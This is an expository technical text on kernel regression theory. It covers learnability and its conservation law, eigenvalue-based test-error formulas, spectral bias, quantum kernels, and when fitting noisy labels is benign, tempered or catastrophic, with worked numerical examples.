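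### Learnability and its conservation law

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of a function a kernel machine learns from n examples, using a quantity called learnability. For a function f whose square averages 1, the machine trains on n inputs labelled with f and returns a function f̂. The learnability of f is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over the data distribution and over training sets. With no examples it is 0, because f̂ is zero everywhere. For a mode it lies between 0 and 1, and an extra example never lowers it.

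The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions, such as the kernel's eigenfunctions, sum to exactly n without a ridge and to less than n with one.

The proof starts from the fact that a kernel machine's prediction is linear in the labels, so some matrix T turns the coefficients of f into those of f̂. The learnability of the i-th function in the set is the i-th diagonal entry of T, and the total is the sum of the diagonal, or trace. Reordering a product of matrices cyclically doesn't change its trace, and here this gives the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, where K is the n by n kernel matrix. At δ = 0 this is the trace of the n by n identity matrix, which is n. With a ridge, each eigenvalue d of the kernel matrix contributes d/(d + δ), which is less than 1, so the total is less than n.

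This argument holds exactly for every data distribution and every kernel with an invertible kernel matrix, both for each individual training set and on average. Simon and colleagues illustrated it on ten points around a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression, and approximately for wide neural networks with various activation functions and depths.

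The conservation law is a no-free-lunch theorem for kernels. The classic no-free-lunch theorem, from 1996, states that all learning algorithms do equally badly when averaged over every possible target function. It seldom helps in practice, because most of those functions are pure noise. The conservation law needs an average over only one basis. If the basis has M functions, every ridgeless kernel trained on n examples has an average learnability of n/M on it. Raising one eigenvalue can only raise the learnability of its own mode and lower that of the others. A function's test error is at least (1 − learnability)², so the machine predicts functions with low learnability badly. Simon and colleagues use this bound to show that any rotation-invariant kernel needs exponentially many examples to learn the parity of a long string of bits.

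So a designer can't improve a kernel across the board. The only thing left to decide is which functions get the learnability.

### From learnability to test error

To turn this into a prediction of test error, Simon and colleagues define a number κ, the effective regularisation, as the positive solution of

n = λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + κ) + … + δ/κ.

The learnability of mode i is then

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

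When δ = 0, the first equation reduces to the conservation law. A mode whose eigenvalue equals κ has a learnability of one half. Modes with eigenvalues well above κ are almost completely learned, and those with eigenvalues well below it are hardly learned at all. As n grows, κ falls below one eigenvalue after another.

Two more formulas complete the set. The overfitting coefficient is

E₀ = n / (n − L₁² − L₂² − …),

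and the average squared error on new, noisy labels is

test error = E₀ × [(1 − L₁)²v₁² + (1 − L₂)²v₂² + … + s²],

where s² is the variance of the label noise. A fully learned mode adds nothing to the bracket. Noise enters in the same way as target power in a mode with zero learnability. If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the bracket equals 1 and the test error is E₀, so the coefficient is the factor by which the machine multiplies noise. It is never below 1. It is close to 1 when many modes each have a little learnability, and it explodes when n modes have nearly all of it.

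These formulas are approximate, unlike the conservation law, which is exact. The derivation treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian random variables, which they are not. Under that assumption, the average of T is a diagonal matrix with entries λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with the same κ for every mode. The conservation law then determines κ, and differentiating with respect to the eigenvalues gives the errors. Peter Sollich had found an equivalent formula by 2001, and physicists and statisticians have since derived it in several other ways, all with a similar assumption. Karkada and colleagues note that it becomes exact only in a limit that no realistic problem satisfies, but it agrees closely with experiments, even for modest n. Its known failures include some contrived examples and certain noisy problems in low dimensions.

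The equation for κ also explains how a machine without a ridge can behave as though it had one. When a mode's eigenvalue λ is far below κ, its term λ/(λ + κ) is almost exactly λ/κ, which has the same form as the ridge term δ/κ. A long tail of weak modes therefore acts like a ridge whose size is the sum of their eigenvalues. The junk coordinates in Zhou and colleagues' regression problem form such a tail.

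It matters in practice whether the data or the ridge determines κ. If the ridge is large, κ is about δ/n, so adding examples while holding δ/n fixed changes little, and training and test error are nearly equal. If the ridge is small, κ depends on n and the spectrum, and the machine interpolates. If early stopping replaces the ridge, n/δ corresponds to training time. Simon and colleagues use this to explain the deep bootstrap, a puzzling observation about neural networks. If training stops after a given number of steps, the test error hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless the network has already fitted that set. Kernel regression on a two-class version of MNIST gave curves of the same shape as a deep network on CIFAR-10, and the switch between the two kinds of behaviour occurred where the formulas predicted.

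### Twenty-four modes, four examples

A small example with 24 equally likely inputs makes the formulas easier to check. Every function on these inputs is a combination of 24 orthogonal functions, so a kernel has 24 modes. The machine trains on four examples with no ridge, so the total learnability is 4.

Kernel A has two favoured modes with eigenvalue 0.9 and 22 others with eigenvalue 1/90. With κ = 0.1, each favoured mode has a learnability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and each of the others has (1/90)/(1/90 + 0.1) = 0.1. The learnabilities add up to 2 × 0.9 + 22 × 0.1 = 4, as required, so κ = 0.1 is correct. Their squares add up to 1.84, so E₀ = 4/(4 − 1.84) = 1.85.

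For a target of unit power, the test error is 1.85 × 0.1² = 0.019 if the target lies in a favoured mode and 1.85 × 0.9² = 1.5 if it lies in an unfavoured one. The second error is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. This happens because, at the four training inputs, a mixture containing a good deal of the favoured functions can match the labels of an unfavoured function. The machine fits the labels with that mixture because the favoured functions have a norm 81 times smaller per unit of power, and the mixture is then wrong at the other twenty inputs.

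A flat kernel has 24 equal eigenvalues. On this set of inputs, each input is similar only to itself under this kernel, so the machine returns the right label at the four training inputs and zero at the other twenty. Each learnability is 4/24, the overfitting coefficient is 1.2, and the error is 0.83 for every target. A direct count also gives 0.83, since the machine is right on 4 of the 24 inputs. For pure noise, the direct count gives 1.17 and the formula gives 1.2, a gap that is typical of the formulas' approximation error.

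| Kernel | Learnability, two favoured modes | Learnability, other 22 | Overfitting coefficient | Error, favoured target | Error, unfavoured target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.019 | 1.5 |
| Two modes dominate completely | 1 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the two favoured eigenvalues are so much larger than the rest that the machine learns their modes perfectly, leaving two units of learnability for the other 22 modes. The coefficient rises to 2.2, so a stronger bias increases the damage from noise as well as from an unsuitable target.

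The conservation law holds for learnability but not for error. Averaged over all 24 modes, kernel A has an error of 1.38 and the flat kernel 0.83, so a bias increases error on average if the target could be anything. Kernel A does better than the flat kernel once 45% of the target's power lies in the two favoured modes, and its error falls to 0.17 when 90% does.

More examples help the two kinds of target at very different rates. For kernel A the formulas predict:

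| Examples | κ | Overfitting coefficient | Error, favoured target | Error, unfavoured target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.019 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.013 | 2.19 | 0.0005 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 6.11 | 0.00005 | 0.20 |

The error in the unfavoured column rises at first. Simon and colleagues showed that, without a ridge, the first examples raise the error of every mode whose eigenvalue is below half of (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). For kernel A this threshold is 0.40, far above the unfavoured modes' eigenvalue of 1/90. The condition also explains earlier published experiments in which kernel machines did worse with a few examples than with none.

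The overfitting coefficient of 6.11 at twenty examples has a different cause. The number of examples is approaching the number of modes, which leaves no long tail of weak modes to absorb the noise. With noisy labels, the test error peaks when the two numbers are equal.

### Spectral bias and task-model alignment

The number of examples a problem needs therefore depends on two properties. Spectral bias is the tendency of a kernel machine to learn modes with large eigenvalues from fewer examples, and task-model alignment is the degree to which the target's power lies in those modes. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) measures alignment with the cumulative power C(i), the share of the target's power in the first i modes. With the same kernel and data, and without noise, if C(i) is at least as high for one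 target as for another at every i, the first target's error relative to its total power is no higher than the second's, whatever the number of examples.

Canatar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The two pairs had almost the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues alone could not explain the difference, but the cumulative power rose much faster for 0s and 1s. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power, and learning was much faster on MNIST. In both experiments the calculated learning curves ran through the measured points.

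However, the calculation assumes more knowledge than a practitioner has. Canatar and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a large labelled dataset, then predicted how a machine trained on part of it would do. This shows that spectrum and alignment are the right quantities, but you can't use the method to choose a kernel in advance for a problem with few labels.

On high-dimensional spheres, the theory predicts that learning happens in stages. A rotation-invariant kernel gives all spherical harmonics of the same degree the same eigenvalue, and in D dimensions there are roughly Dᵏ/k! harmonics of degree k. With D = 100, that is 100 linear functions, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones. The machine needs a comparable number of examples to learn the functions of each degree. While it is learning the quadratic ones, any cubic part of the target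 acts as extra label noise, and the eigenvalues of the higher degrees act as an extra ridge. With noisy labels, each stage can have its own peak in the test error, and a large enough ridge removes it. Canatar and colleagues found that when all the eigenvalues are equal, the best ridge, in suitable units, equals the noise variance at every sample size.

Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*. They work with the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on a finite sample and bound the error by how far these would shift under an ideal sample of the same size. Their bound avoids the Gaussian assumption behind the formulas above, which they object to. In their experiments, they used synthetic targets that each lay along a single eigenvector, and the test error rose as the eigenvalue fell. Adding a ridge slightly increased the error for most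 targets and reduced it only for those at the bottom of the spectrum.

They also conclude that training error has little power to predict test error, which is certainly true for an exact fit. With a ridge, however, the formulas of Simon and colleagues imply that training error equals test error times (δ/nκ)², a factor that does not depend on the target. Training error is then informative, provided that κ is known and the ridge is large enough that the factor is not tiny.

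### Predicting the modes from raw data

All of this assumes the modes are known. Finding them usually means building a large kernel matrix and computing its eigenvectors numerically, and it is hard to tell from the resulting numbers what the eigenfunctions are. Karkada and colleagues instead propose an approximate formula for the modes of rotation-invariant kernels on real data. It uses the covariance matrix of the data and a polynomial expansion of the target.

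The first step is to rewrite the kernel. Among inputs of one fixed length, a rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the inner product x·x′, so it has a power series

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + c₂(x·x′)²/2! + c₃(x·x′)³/3! + …

For the fixed length, Karkada and colleagues use the typical length r of an input. The Gaussian kernel of width σ then has coefficients c_ℓ = exp(−r²/σ²)/σ^(2ℓ). The second step is to find the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on. Pick a whole number αᵢ, possibly zero, for each direction, and let ℓ be their sum. The formula assigns to this choice a mode with eigenvalue

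λ = c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

The eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction i, with degree αᵢ. In a coordinate z scaled to variance 1, the first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Karkada and colleagues call the whole proposal the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution.

The Gaussian kernel in one dimension shows where the polynomials come from. Its features are 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, all multiplied by the same factor. If the kernel is much wider than the data, that factor is close to 1 and each feature is far smaller than the one before. The direction of greatest spread is then almost exactly the constant feature, and the next is x. The third comes from x², which is not orthogonal to the constant, so you subtract its average and get x² − γ. Continuing in this way gives the Hermite polynomials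 if the data are Gaussian, and the Legendre polynomials if they are spread evenly over an interval. Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a kernel whose coefficients c_ℓ fall off very fast.

The formula implies that a kernel machine can learn a higher-degree function before a lower-degree one. Suppose the Gaussian kernel has width 6 and the data have principal variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. Relative to the constant mode, the linear functions of the three directions have eigenvalues of 0.111, 0.028 and 0.007, and the quadratic function of the first direction has an eigenvalue of (4/36)² = 0.012. The machine therefore learns the quadratic function of the first direction before the linear function of the third.

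Karkada and colleagues then fed the predicted modes into the test-error formulas for CIFAR-5m (several million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10), SVHN and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The targets included single polynomials and real two-class tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals or even house numbers from odd ones. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the formula also predicted how many examples the machine needed, including constant factors.

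Finding the target's coefficients still requires labelled data. Real images are not quite Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly, and treating them as orthogonal counts some of the target's power twice. Karkada and colleagues removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time before measuring the coefficients, typically for 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 images. They need to do this only once per target, because the coefficients do not depend on the kernel. For images, then, a rotation-invariant kernel machine learns little from the data beyond a covariance matrix and one polynomial expansion.

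The ansatz fails in three known ways.

- Narrow kernels break it. The argument needs each coefficient c_ℓ to be much larger than γ₁c_{ℓ+1}, and as the width of the Gaussian kernel shrinks, this stops being true.
- Kernels with a sharp peak, such as the Laplace kernel and the neural tangent kernel of networks with the common ReLU activation function, need inputs of nearly equal length. This requires variance spread over many directions. The measure is the effective dimension, (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)²/(γ₁² + γ₂² + …), and for the Laplace kernel a value of about 20 or more was usually enough. To get there with SVHN and ImageNet, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to the same length, so some of the success with these kernels belongs to the preprocessing. The smooth Gaussian kernel worked at an effective dimension of 7.
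- The data must be Gaussian enough. Agreement got worse from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST, and worse again on a table of mushroom characteristics. Oddly, the more complicated datasets are the easier ones for this theory.

A further problem with the Laplace kernel is that its coefficients grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues rise indefinitely beyond some degree. Karkada and colleagues cut the series off, usually between degrees 5 and 10, and the agreement remains good.

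### Quantum kernels: capacity without a useful bias

Some proposals for machine learning on quantum computers amount to kernels with enormous feature spaces. The state of d qubits, the units of quantum information, is a vector with 2ᵈ components. A quantum kernel encodes each input as such a state and compares two inputs by the overlap between their states. Proponents hoped that a feature space too large for an ordinary computer to handle would bring an advantage, but these proposals fail.

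A kernel's spectrum can prevent learning altogether, as Kübler, Buchholz and Schölkopf proved in *The Inductive Bias of Quantum Kernels*. Their theorem covers circuits that encode each of the d input coordinates in its own qubit, with states that vary by more than a fixed amount over the data. If the number of examples grows no faster than some power of d, then for large d the machine's error on any target function is, with high probability, almost as large as that of predicting zero, and no choice of ridge helps. The machine fails because the kernel's largest eigenvalue is tiny, and the proof that a tiny largest eigenvalue causes this failure applies to all kernels, quantum or not.

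*Bandwidth Enables Generalization in Quantum Kernel Models* (Canatar, Peters and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of a kernel machine that memorises its training set and learns nothing else. Every input coordinate is either 0 or π, and the kernel is the product of cos²((xⱼ − xⱼ′)/2) over the coordinates. If two inputs differ in any coordinate, that factor is zero and so is the kernel. This is the flat kernel of the 24-mode example on a larger scale. The target is the cosine of the last coordinate, which linear regression learns easily. For inputs spread evenly between −π and π, the same kernel has 3ᵈ modes, where d is the number of coordinates, each encoded in one qubit. At 40 qubits that is about 10¹⁹ modes, so with a million examples the average learnability would be about one part in ten trillion.

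The remedy, familiar from Gaussian kernels, is to widen the kernel. Canatar and colleagues multiplied every coordinate by a number c below 1 before encoding it, so that the states of different inputs overlap. The spectrum then decays, and well-aligned targets can be learned from a number of examples that grows only as a power of d. But c can be too small. As it approaches zero, all inputs get the same state, only one eigenvalue remains non-zero, and the machine can learn only a constant. In simulations with 22 qubits, tuning c for a kernel thought to be hard for ordinary computers to compute raised accuracy on three two-class tasks, from 54% to 93% on clothing photographs, from 63% to 92% on handwritten Japanese characters, and from 50% (chance) to 79% on astronomical data. Tuning also improved the kernel's alignment with these tasks, which a better spectrum alone does not guarantee.

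Kübler and colleagues tried a more specific bias. They generated labels by running the inputs through a random quantum circuit and measuring its first qubit, and gave one kernel machine access to that qubit only. It learned the target at every size tested, up to seven qubits. The full quantum kernel and a Gaussian kernel both fitted the training data but failed on new data. A kernel restricted to the wrong qubit could not fit even the training data, so a small function space did not help when it lacked the right functions. The successful kernel cannot be used for large circuits because all of its useful eigenvalues shrink exponentially with d, and estimating it accurately enough takes exponentially many measurements.

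Kübler and colleagues concluded that a quantum advantage requires knowledge about the problem that a quantum circuit can encode and an ordinary kernel cannot. Widening the kernel does not add such knowledge. According to *On the similarity of bandwidth-tuned quantum kernels and classical kernels* (2025), bandwidth tuning gives a quantum kernel a decaying spectrum, which lets it generalise, but also removes its potential for an advantage over classical kernels.

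## When does fitting noise do harm?

A kernel machine multiplies the noise in its training labels by its overfitting coefficient, which was 1.85 in the example with 24 modes and four training points. Whether interpolation is safe in general depends on how the coefficient changes as the training set grows. It can fall to 1, settle at some larger number, or grow without limit.

### Three kinds of overfitting

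Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) named each outcome in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They fix a data distribution with noisy labels and study the limit of the average test error as the training set grows.

| | Regression | Classification with K classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible error | the lowest possible error |
| Tempered | a finite error above the lowest | an error between the lowest and guessing |
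| Catastrophic | infinity | 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing |

Theorists had already studied benign overfitting in some depth. The tempered category was new, and Mallinar and colleagues argued that many interpolating methods used in practice fall into it.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple tempered method. In regression with noise of variance s², its error tends to 2s², because the label it copies and the new label each contribute s². Averaging over a number of neighbours that grows like log n is benign because it removes the noise from the prediction, but the average no longer fits the training labels exactly. A polynomial of high enough degree to fit every training point swings wildly between the points, and its error diverges.

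A method can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. One old method predicts with a weighted average of all the training labels, where a label's weight goes to infinity as the new input approaches that label's input. The prediction matches each noisy label in a very narrow spike and is a sensible average everywhere else.

### Why a power-law spectrum gives a finite price

For kernel machines, the eigenvalue formulas determine which kind applies. As n grows, the effective regularisation κ shrinks towards zero, so the learnability of every mode with a positive eigenvalue tends to 1. The target then contributes less and less to the test error, leaving E₀s² in the limit.

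Without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to n, so the formula for the coefficient becomes

E₀ = n / [L₁(1 − L₁) + L₂(1 − L₂) + …].

A mode adds to the denominator only if the machine has partly learned it, so modes with a learnability near 0 or 1 add almost nothing.

Mallinar and colleagues showed that if the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), with α > 1, then E₀ tends to α. They derived this using two integrals whose complicated parts cancel, and suspected that there was a simpler derivation, like the one below.

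1. Since Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), lowering κ by one per cent raises Lᵢ by 0.01 × Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).
2. The learnabilities sum to n. Lowering κ by one per cent therefore takes 0.01 × [L₁(1 − L₁) + L₂(1 − L₂) + …] extra examples, which is an increase in n of 1/E₀ per cent.
3. Read the other way round, one per cent more data lowers κ by E₀ per cent.
4. With eigenvalues i^(−α), Lᵢ = 1/(1 + κi^α), which depends on i only through the product κ^(1/α) × i. For small κ the sum of the learnabilities is then proportional to κ^(−1/α). It must equal n, so κ is proportional to n^(−α), and one per cent more data lowers κ by α per cent. Hence E₀ = α.

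Step 3 holds for any spectrum, so it also covers the other cases. If the eigenvalues fall faster than every power of i, κ falls faster than every power of n, and the coefficient diverges. If the eigenvalues fall so slowly that their sum is barely finite, κ falls about as fast as 1/n, and the coefficient tends to 1.

| i-th eigenvalue | Ridge | Limit of E₀ | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i × (log i)^a), with a > 1 | none | 1 | benign |
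| i^(−α), with α > 1 | none | α | tempered |
| i^(−log i) | none | infinity, growing like 2 log n | catastrophic |
| any with a finite sum | fixed, above zero | 1 | benign |

Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel in a finite dimension that falls slowly enough for the top row.

In the last row, the ridge δ is fixed, so the equation for κ keeps κ at or above δ/n. The eigenvalues have a finite sum, so the number of them above δ/n becomes a vanishing fraction of n. Learnability is therefore concentrated on few modes compared with n, the sum of the squared learnabilities is negligible next to n, and E₀ tends to 1. Since κ still goes to zero, the machine also learns the target.

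### Stopping early works like a ridge

Stopping gradient descent before it fits the labels has nearly the same effect as ridge regression. If gradient descent starts from the zero function and takes very small steps on the total squared error, then after time t it has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−2tμ) of the component of the labels along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue μ. Ridge regression fits a fraction μ/(μ + δ). If δ = 1/(2t), the two fractions agree when μ is very small or very large, and differ by at most about 0.2 in between, so stopping at time t is roughly equivalent to a ridge of 1/(2t). Gradient descent first fits the directions with large eigenvalues, which usually carry most of the target, and would fit the rest of the noise later.

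### What this predicts for two familiar kernels

For data on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall like i^(−(1 + 1/d)), so the limiting test error without a ridge should be (1 + 1/d)s². That is 2s² in one dimension, 1.5s² in two and 1.1s² in ten. The eigenvalues of a fully connected ReLU network's neural tangent kernel fall at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere.

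The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall roughly like exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power, so its overfitting is catastrophic. In two dimensions they fall roughly like exp(−i), which makes κ about exp(−n) and the coefficient about n, so with a thousand examples the noise is multiplied by about a thousand.

Mallinar and colleagues tested the three cases on points spread evenly over a sphere, with labels of pure noise, so that the right answer was zero everywhere. As n grew, the error approached zero for the Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.1, levelled off above zero for the Laplace kernel without a ridge, and diverged for the Gaussian kernel without a ridge. They also built artificial machines whose features were independent Gaussian variables and whose eigenvalues followed an exact power law, and measured an error close to αs² at about a thousand examples.

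### A check in one dimension

For the Laplace kernel at d = 1, a hand calculation gives a test error of 5/3 s², not the predicted 2s². Between two neighbouring training points, the Laplace interpolant approaches a straight line as the points get closer together. Suppose the true function is zero and the two labels are independent noise, e₁ and e₂. At a fraction u of the way across the gap, the interpolant's value is (1 − u)e₁ + ue₂, with variance [(1 − u)² + u²]s². A new input is equally likely to land anywhere in the gap, so the average variance is 2/3 s². The noise in the new label adds s², giving a total of 5/3 s².

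The formula correctly predicts that the limit is finite, above s² and proportional to the noise, but it overstates the excess by half. The error comes from assuming that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. In one dimension they are sines and cosines of a single number, and the values of the first two at an input determine all the others. Mallinar and colleagues found that the excess for Laplace kernels on spheres shrinks like 1/d, but they could not tell from their measurements whether it equals 1/d or a constant fraction of it.

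The Gaussian assumption can fail much worse than that. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, compared the Laplace kernel on a disc with the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Without a ridge, the error due to noise stayed bounded for the Laplace kernel and diverged for the neural tangent kernel, although independent features with a power-law spectrum would give a bounded error in both cases. The eigenvalues alone therefore do not determine whether the error stays bounded. Cheng and colleagues proved that a strong enough ridge removes the problem. If the ridge divided by n is at least the n-th eigenvalue, their error bounds for dependent features match those for independent ones. The Gaussian assumption is therefore least safe for interpolation, which uses no ridge.

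### Fixed dimension: why smooth interpolants stay wrong

Several proofs without that assumption show that interpolation with ordinary kernels is not benign when the dimension stays fixed. The proof in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* covers every width of the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, including widths chosen after seeing the data. With n training points in d dimensions, neighbouring points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the interpolant is too smooth to return quickly to the target after fitting a noisy label, so it is wrong in a region around each noisy point, and together these regions fill a constant fraction of the space. If the kernel is much narrower than the spacing, the interpolant drops to zero between the points and misses the target there. The two cases overlap, so together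 they cover every width.

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, reached the same conclusion for the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. They placed the inputs on an evenly spaced grid around a circle, or on its higher-dimensional counterpart, so they could write the error exactly in terms of the kernel's frequencies. Narrowing the kernel reduces the error from noise but raises the error in approximating the target, and no choice of width sends both to zero.

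In *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) proved a slightly weaker result for random inputs and a wider class of kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks on spheres. They showed that the interpolant's excess error cannot fall as fast as n^(−ε) for any ε > 0. As they acknowledge, the error could still shrink like 1/log n, so the theorem does not quite rule out benign overfitting.

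*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, February 2026) proves the most general result so far, which keeps the preference for smoothness but does not require a kernel. A Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives up to some order k have absolute values with a finite integral when raised to the power p. With p = 2, this gives the RKHS of the Laplace kernel, among others, but with any other p there is no kernel and no formula like K⁻¹y. The paper proves that, for k between d/p and 1.5d/p, every interpolant whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has excess error above some positive constant, however many examples there are. For p = 2, this range includes the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions from three upwards.

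The proof is a budget calculation.

1. Put a small bump on each training point, just high enough to match its label and narrow enough not to touch its neighbours. The p-th power of this function's norm is about n^(kp/d), so the smoothest interpolant costs no more than that.
2. A constant fraction of the training points have noisy labels and are about n^(−1/d) or more from their nearest neighbour.
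3. Shared among these points, the budget allows each about n^(kp/d − 1). A standard inequality limits how far a function can move near a point given the norm it uses there. With that budget it cannot get away from the noisy label until it is about n^(−1/d) away.
4. Each noisy point thus spoils a ball with a volume of about 1/n. There are about n such balls, so the total does not shrink.

The constant gets smaller as the permitted norm gets larger, so the theorem leaves room for interpolants that are far rougher than necessary.

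Fitting noise can do harm even when the labels are not fitted exactly. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) considered any function whose training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. For kernels with Sobolev norms in a similar range, the excess error of such a function stays above a positive constant. The same holds for the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks on part of a sphere. With these kernels, stopping training somewhat too late therefore leaves excess error that more data will not remove.

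### Growing dimension: a ridge nobody added

The effect of fitting noise changes when the dimension d grows with the sample size n. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2020) studied kernels that depend on the scaled inner product x·x′/d, with d proportional to n, and found that the kernel matrix then contains an implicit ridge term.

Take K(x, x′) = exp(x·x′/d), with inputs whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1. For two different inputs, x·x′/d is close to 0, so the kernel is almost exactly 1 + x·x′/d. For an input compared with itself, x·x/d is close to 1, so the kernel is about e ≈ 2.718, while the linear approximation gives 2. The kernel matrix is therefore that of the linear kernel 1 + x·x′/d with 0.718 added to every diagonal entry, which is the same as adding a ridge of 0.718. A new input differs from all the training inputs, so its kernel values don't include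 the extra 0.718. The machine fits every training label exactly, but on new inputs it gives the predictions of linear regression with a ridge.

The size of this built-in ridge depends on the curvature of the kernel and the spread of the data, so it may not suit the problem. Liang and Rakhlin computed their error bound for 500 examples in 100 dimensions, varying how quickly the variance of the data falls from one direction to the next. With a fast fall, the noise term was 14.3 and the term for the target was 0.08. With a slow fall, they were 0.19 and 1.6. The built-in ridge was too small in the first case and too large in the second, and only data in between give a good balance. Handwritten digits appear to be in between, since the best added ridge for nearly all pairs of MNIST digits, out of nine values from 0 to 1.28, was 0.

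The theorem is limited, though, because when n is proportional to d, the kernel machine learns little beyond a linear function, as the staged learning on high-dimensional spheres would suggest.

### Adding the spike by hand

High dimension produces this effect by accident, but you can also design a kernel to have it in any dimension. Mallinar and colleagues point out that adding a constant δ to a kernel only when its two inputs are identical changes the kernel matrix from K to K + δI. The machine then interpolates the training data and agrees with ridge regression at every other input.

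That kernel is discontinuous, but a very narrow peak has the same effect. In the two-point example with a Laplace kernel of width 1, a ridge of 0.1 lowered the prediction at x = 0 from 1 to 0.863. If you instead add a second Laplace kernel of height 0.1 and tiny width to the first, the fitted function is the ridge solution plus two spikes so narrow that almost no new input falls on them: one of height 0.137 at x = 0, which brings the prediction there back up to 1, and a matching one at x = 1.

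Haas and colleagues proved that such "spiky-smooth" kernels can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension, provided that the spike becomes narrower as the data grow. A single narrow kernel fails because its interpolant falls to zero between the data points, whereas here the smooth part fits the target and the spikes fit the noise. The result doesn't contradict the proofs against benign overfitting with ordinary kernels, because the spiky-smooth interpolant is much rougher than the minimum-norm interpolant of the smooth kernel alone and so lies outside the class that those theorems cover. Haas and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting depends on the size of the interpolant's derivatives, which must be very large, and not on the dimension.

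However, this kind of harmless interpolation has no advantage over ridge regression, because the height of the spike acts as the ridge parameter and still has to be chosen well.

### Why the Gaussian and Laplace kernels looked alike

In theory, overfitting is catastrophic for interpolating Gaussian machines and tempered for interpolating Laplace machines. This seems to conflict with the 2018 experiments of Belkin and colleagues, in which the two had similar test errors on real data.

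Dimension explains most of when fitting noise does harm. Once the Gaussian kernel's coefficient starts to diverge, it grows about like n^(2/d). Going from 10,000 examples to a million multiplies the coefficient by 100 in two dimensions, by 2.5 in ten and by 1.2 in fifty. Mallinar and colleagues found that a higher dimension delays the divergence, and on a sphere in about a thousand dimensions it had not begun at a million examples. The d in the formula is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. For MNIST digits this is surely lower than the number of pixels, but the Gaussian kernel showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting there either.

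Classification error also hides some of the damage from fitting noise. Squared error counts every deviation of the fitted function, but a deviation causes a classification error only if it is large enough to change the predicted class. Haas and colleagues note that benign overfitting is more common in classification than in regression.

Even so, in the 2018 experiments, fitting wrong labels on MNIST harmed the Gaussian machine more than the Laplace machine. Mallinar and colleagues repeated the comparison over many noise levels and again found the Laplace kernel less sensitive to noise. The theory predicts this difference, but it is small at these sizes and dimensions.

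### The double descent peak

The overfitting coefficient also accounts for double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as a model gains parameters. The peak comes where the number of parameters is about equal to the number of training examples.

Take a kernel with M modes, all with the same eigenvalue, and no ridge. If M is smaller than n, the machine learns every mode completely, and the coefficient is n/(n − M). If M is larger than n, each learnability is n/M, the squares add up to n²/M, and the coefficient is M/(M − n). With 100 examples:

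| Modes | 50 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting coefficient | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | 101 | 11 | 2 | 1.11 |

At M = n exactly one function fits the labels, so the machine returns it however wildly it varies. With more modes there are many exact fits, and the noise spreads thinly across the modes. A small ridge flattens the peak. At 100 modes, a ridge of 1% of the kernel matrix's average eigenvalue lowers the coefficient from infinity to 5.5, and a ridge of 10% lowers it to 2.1.

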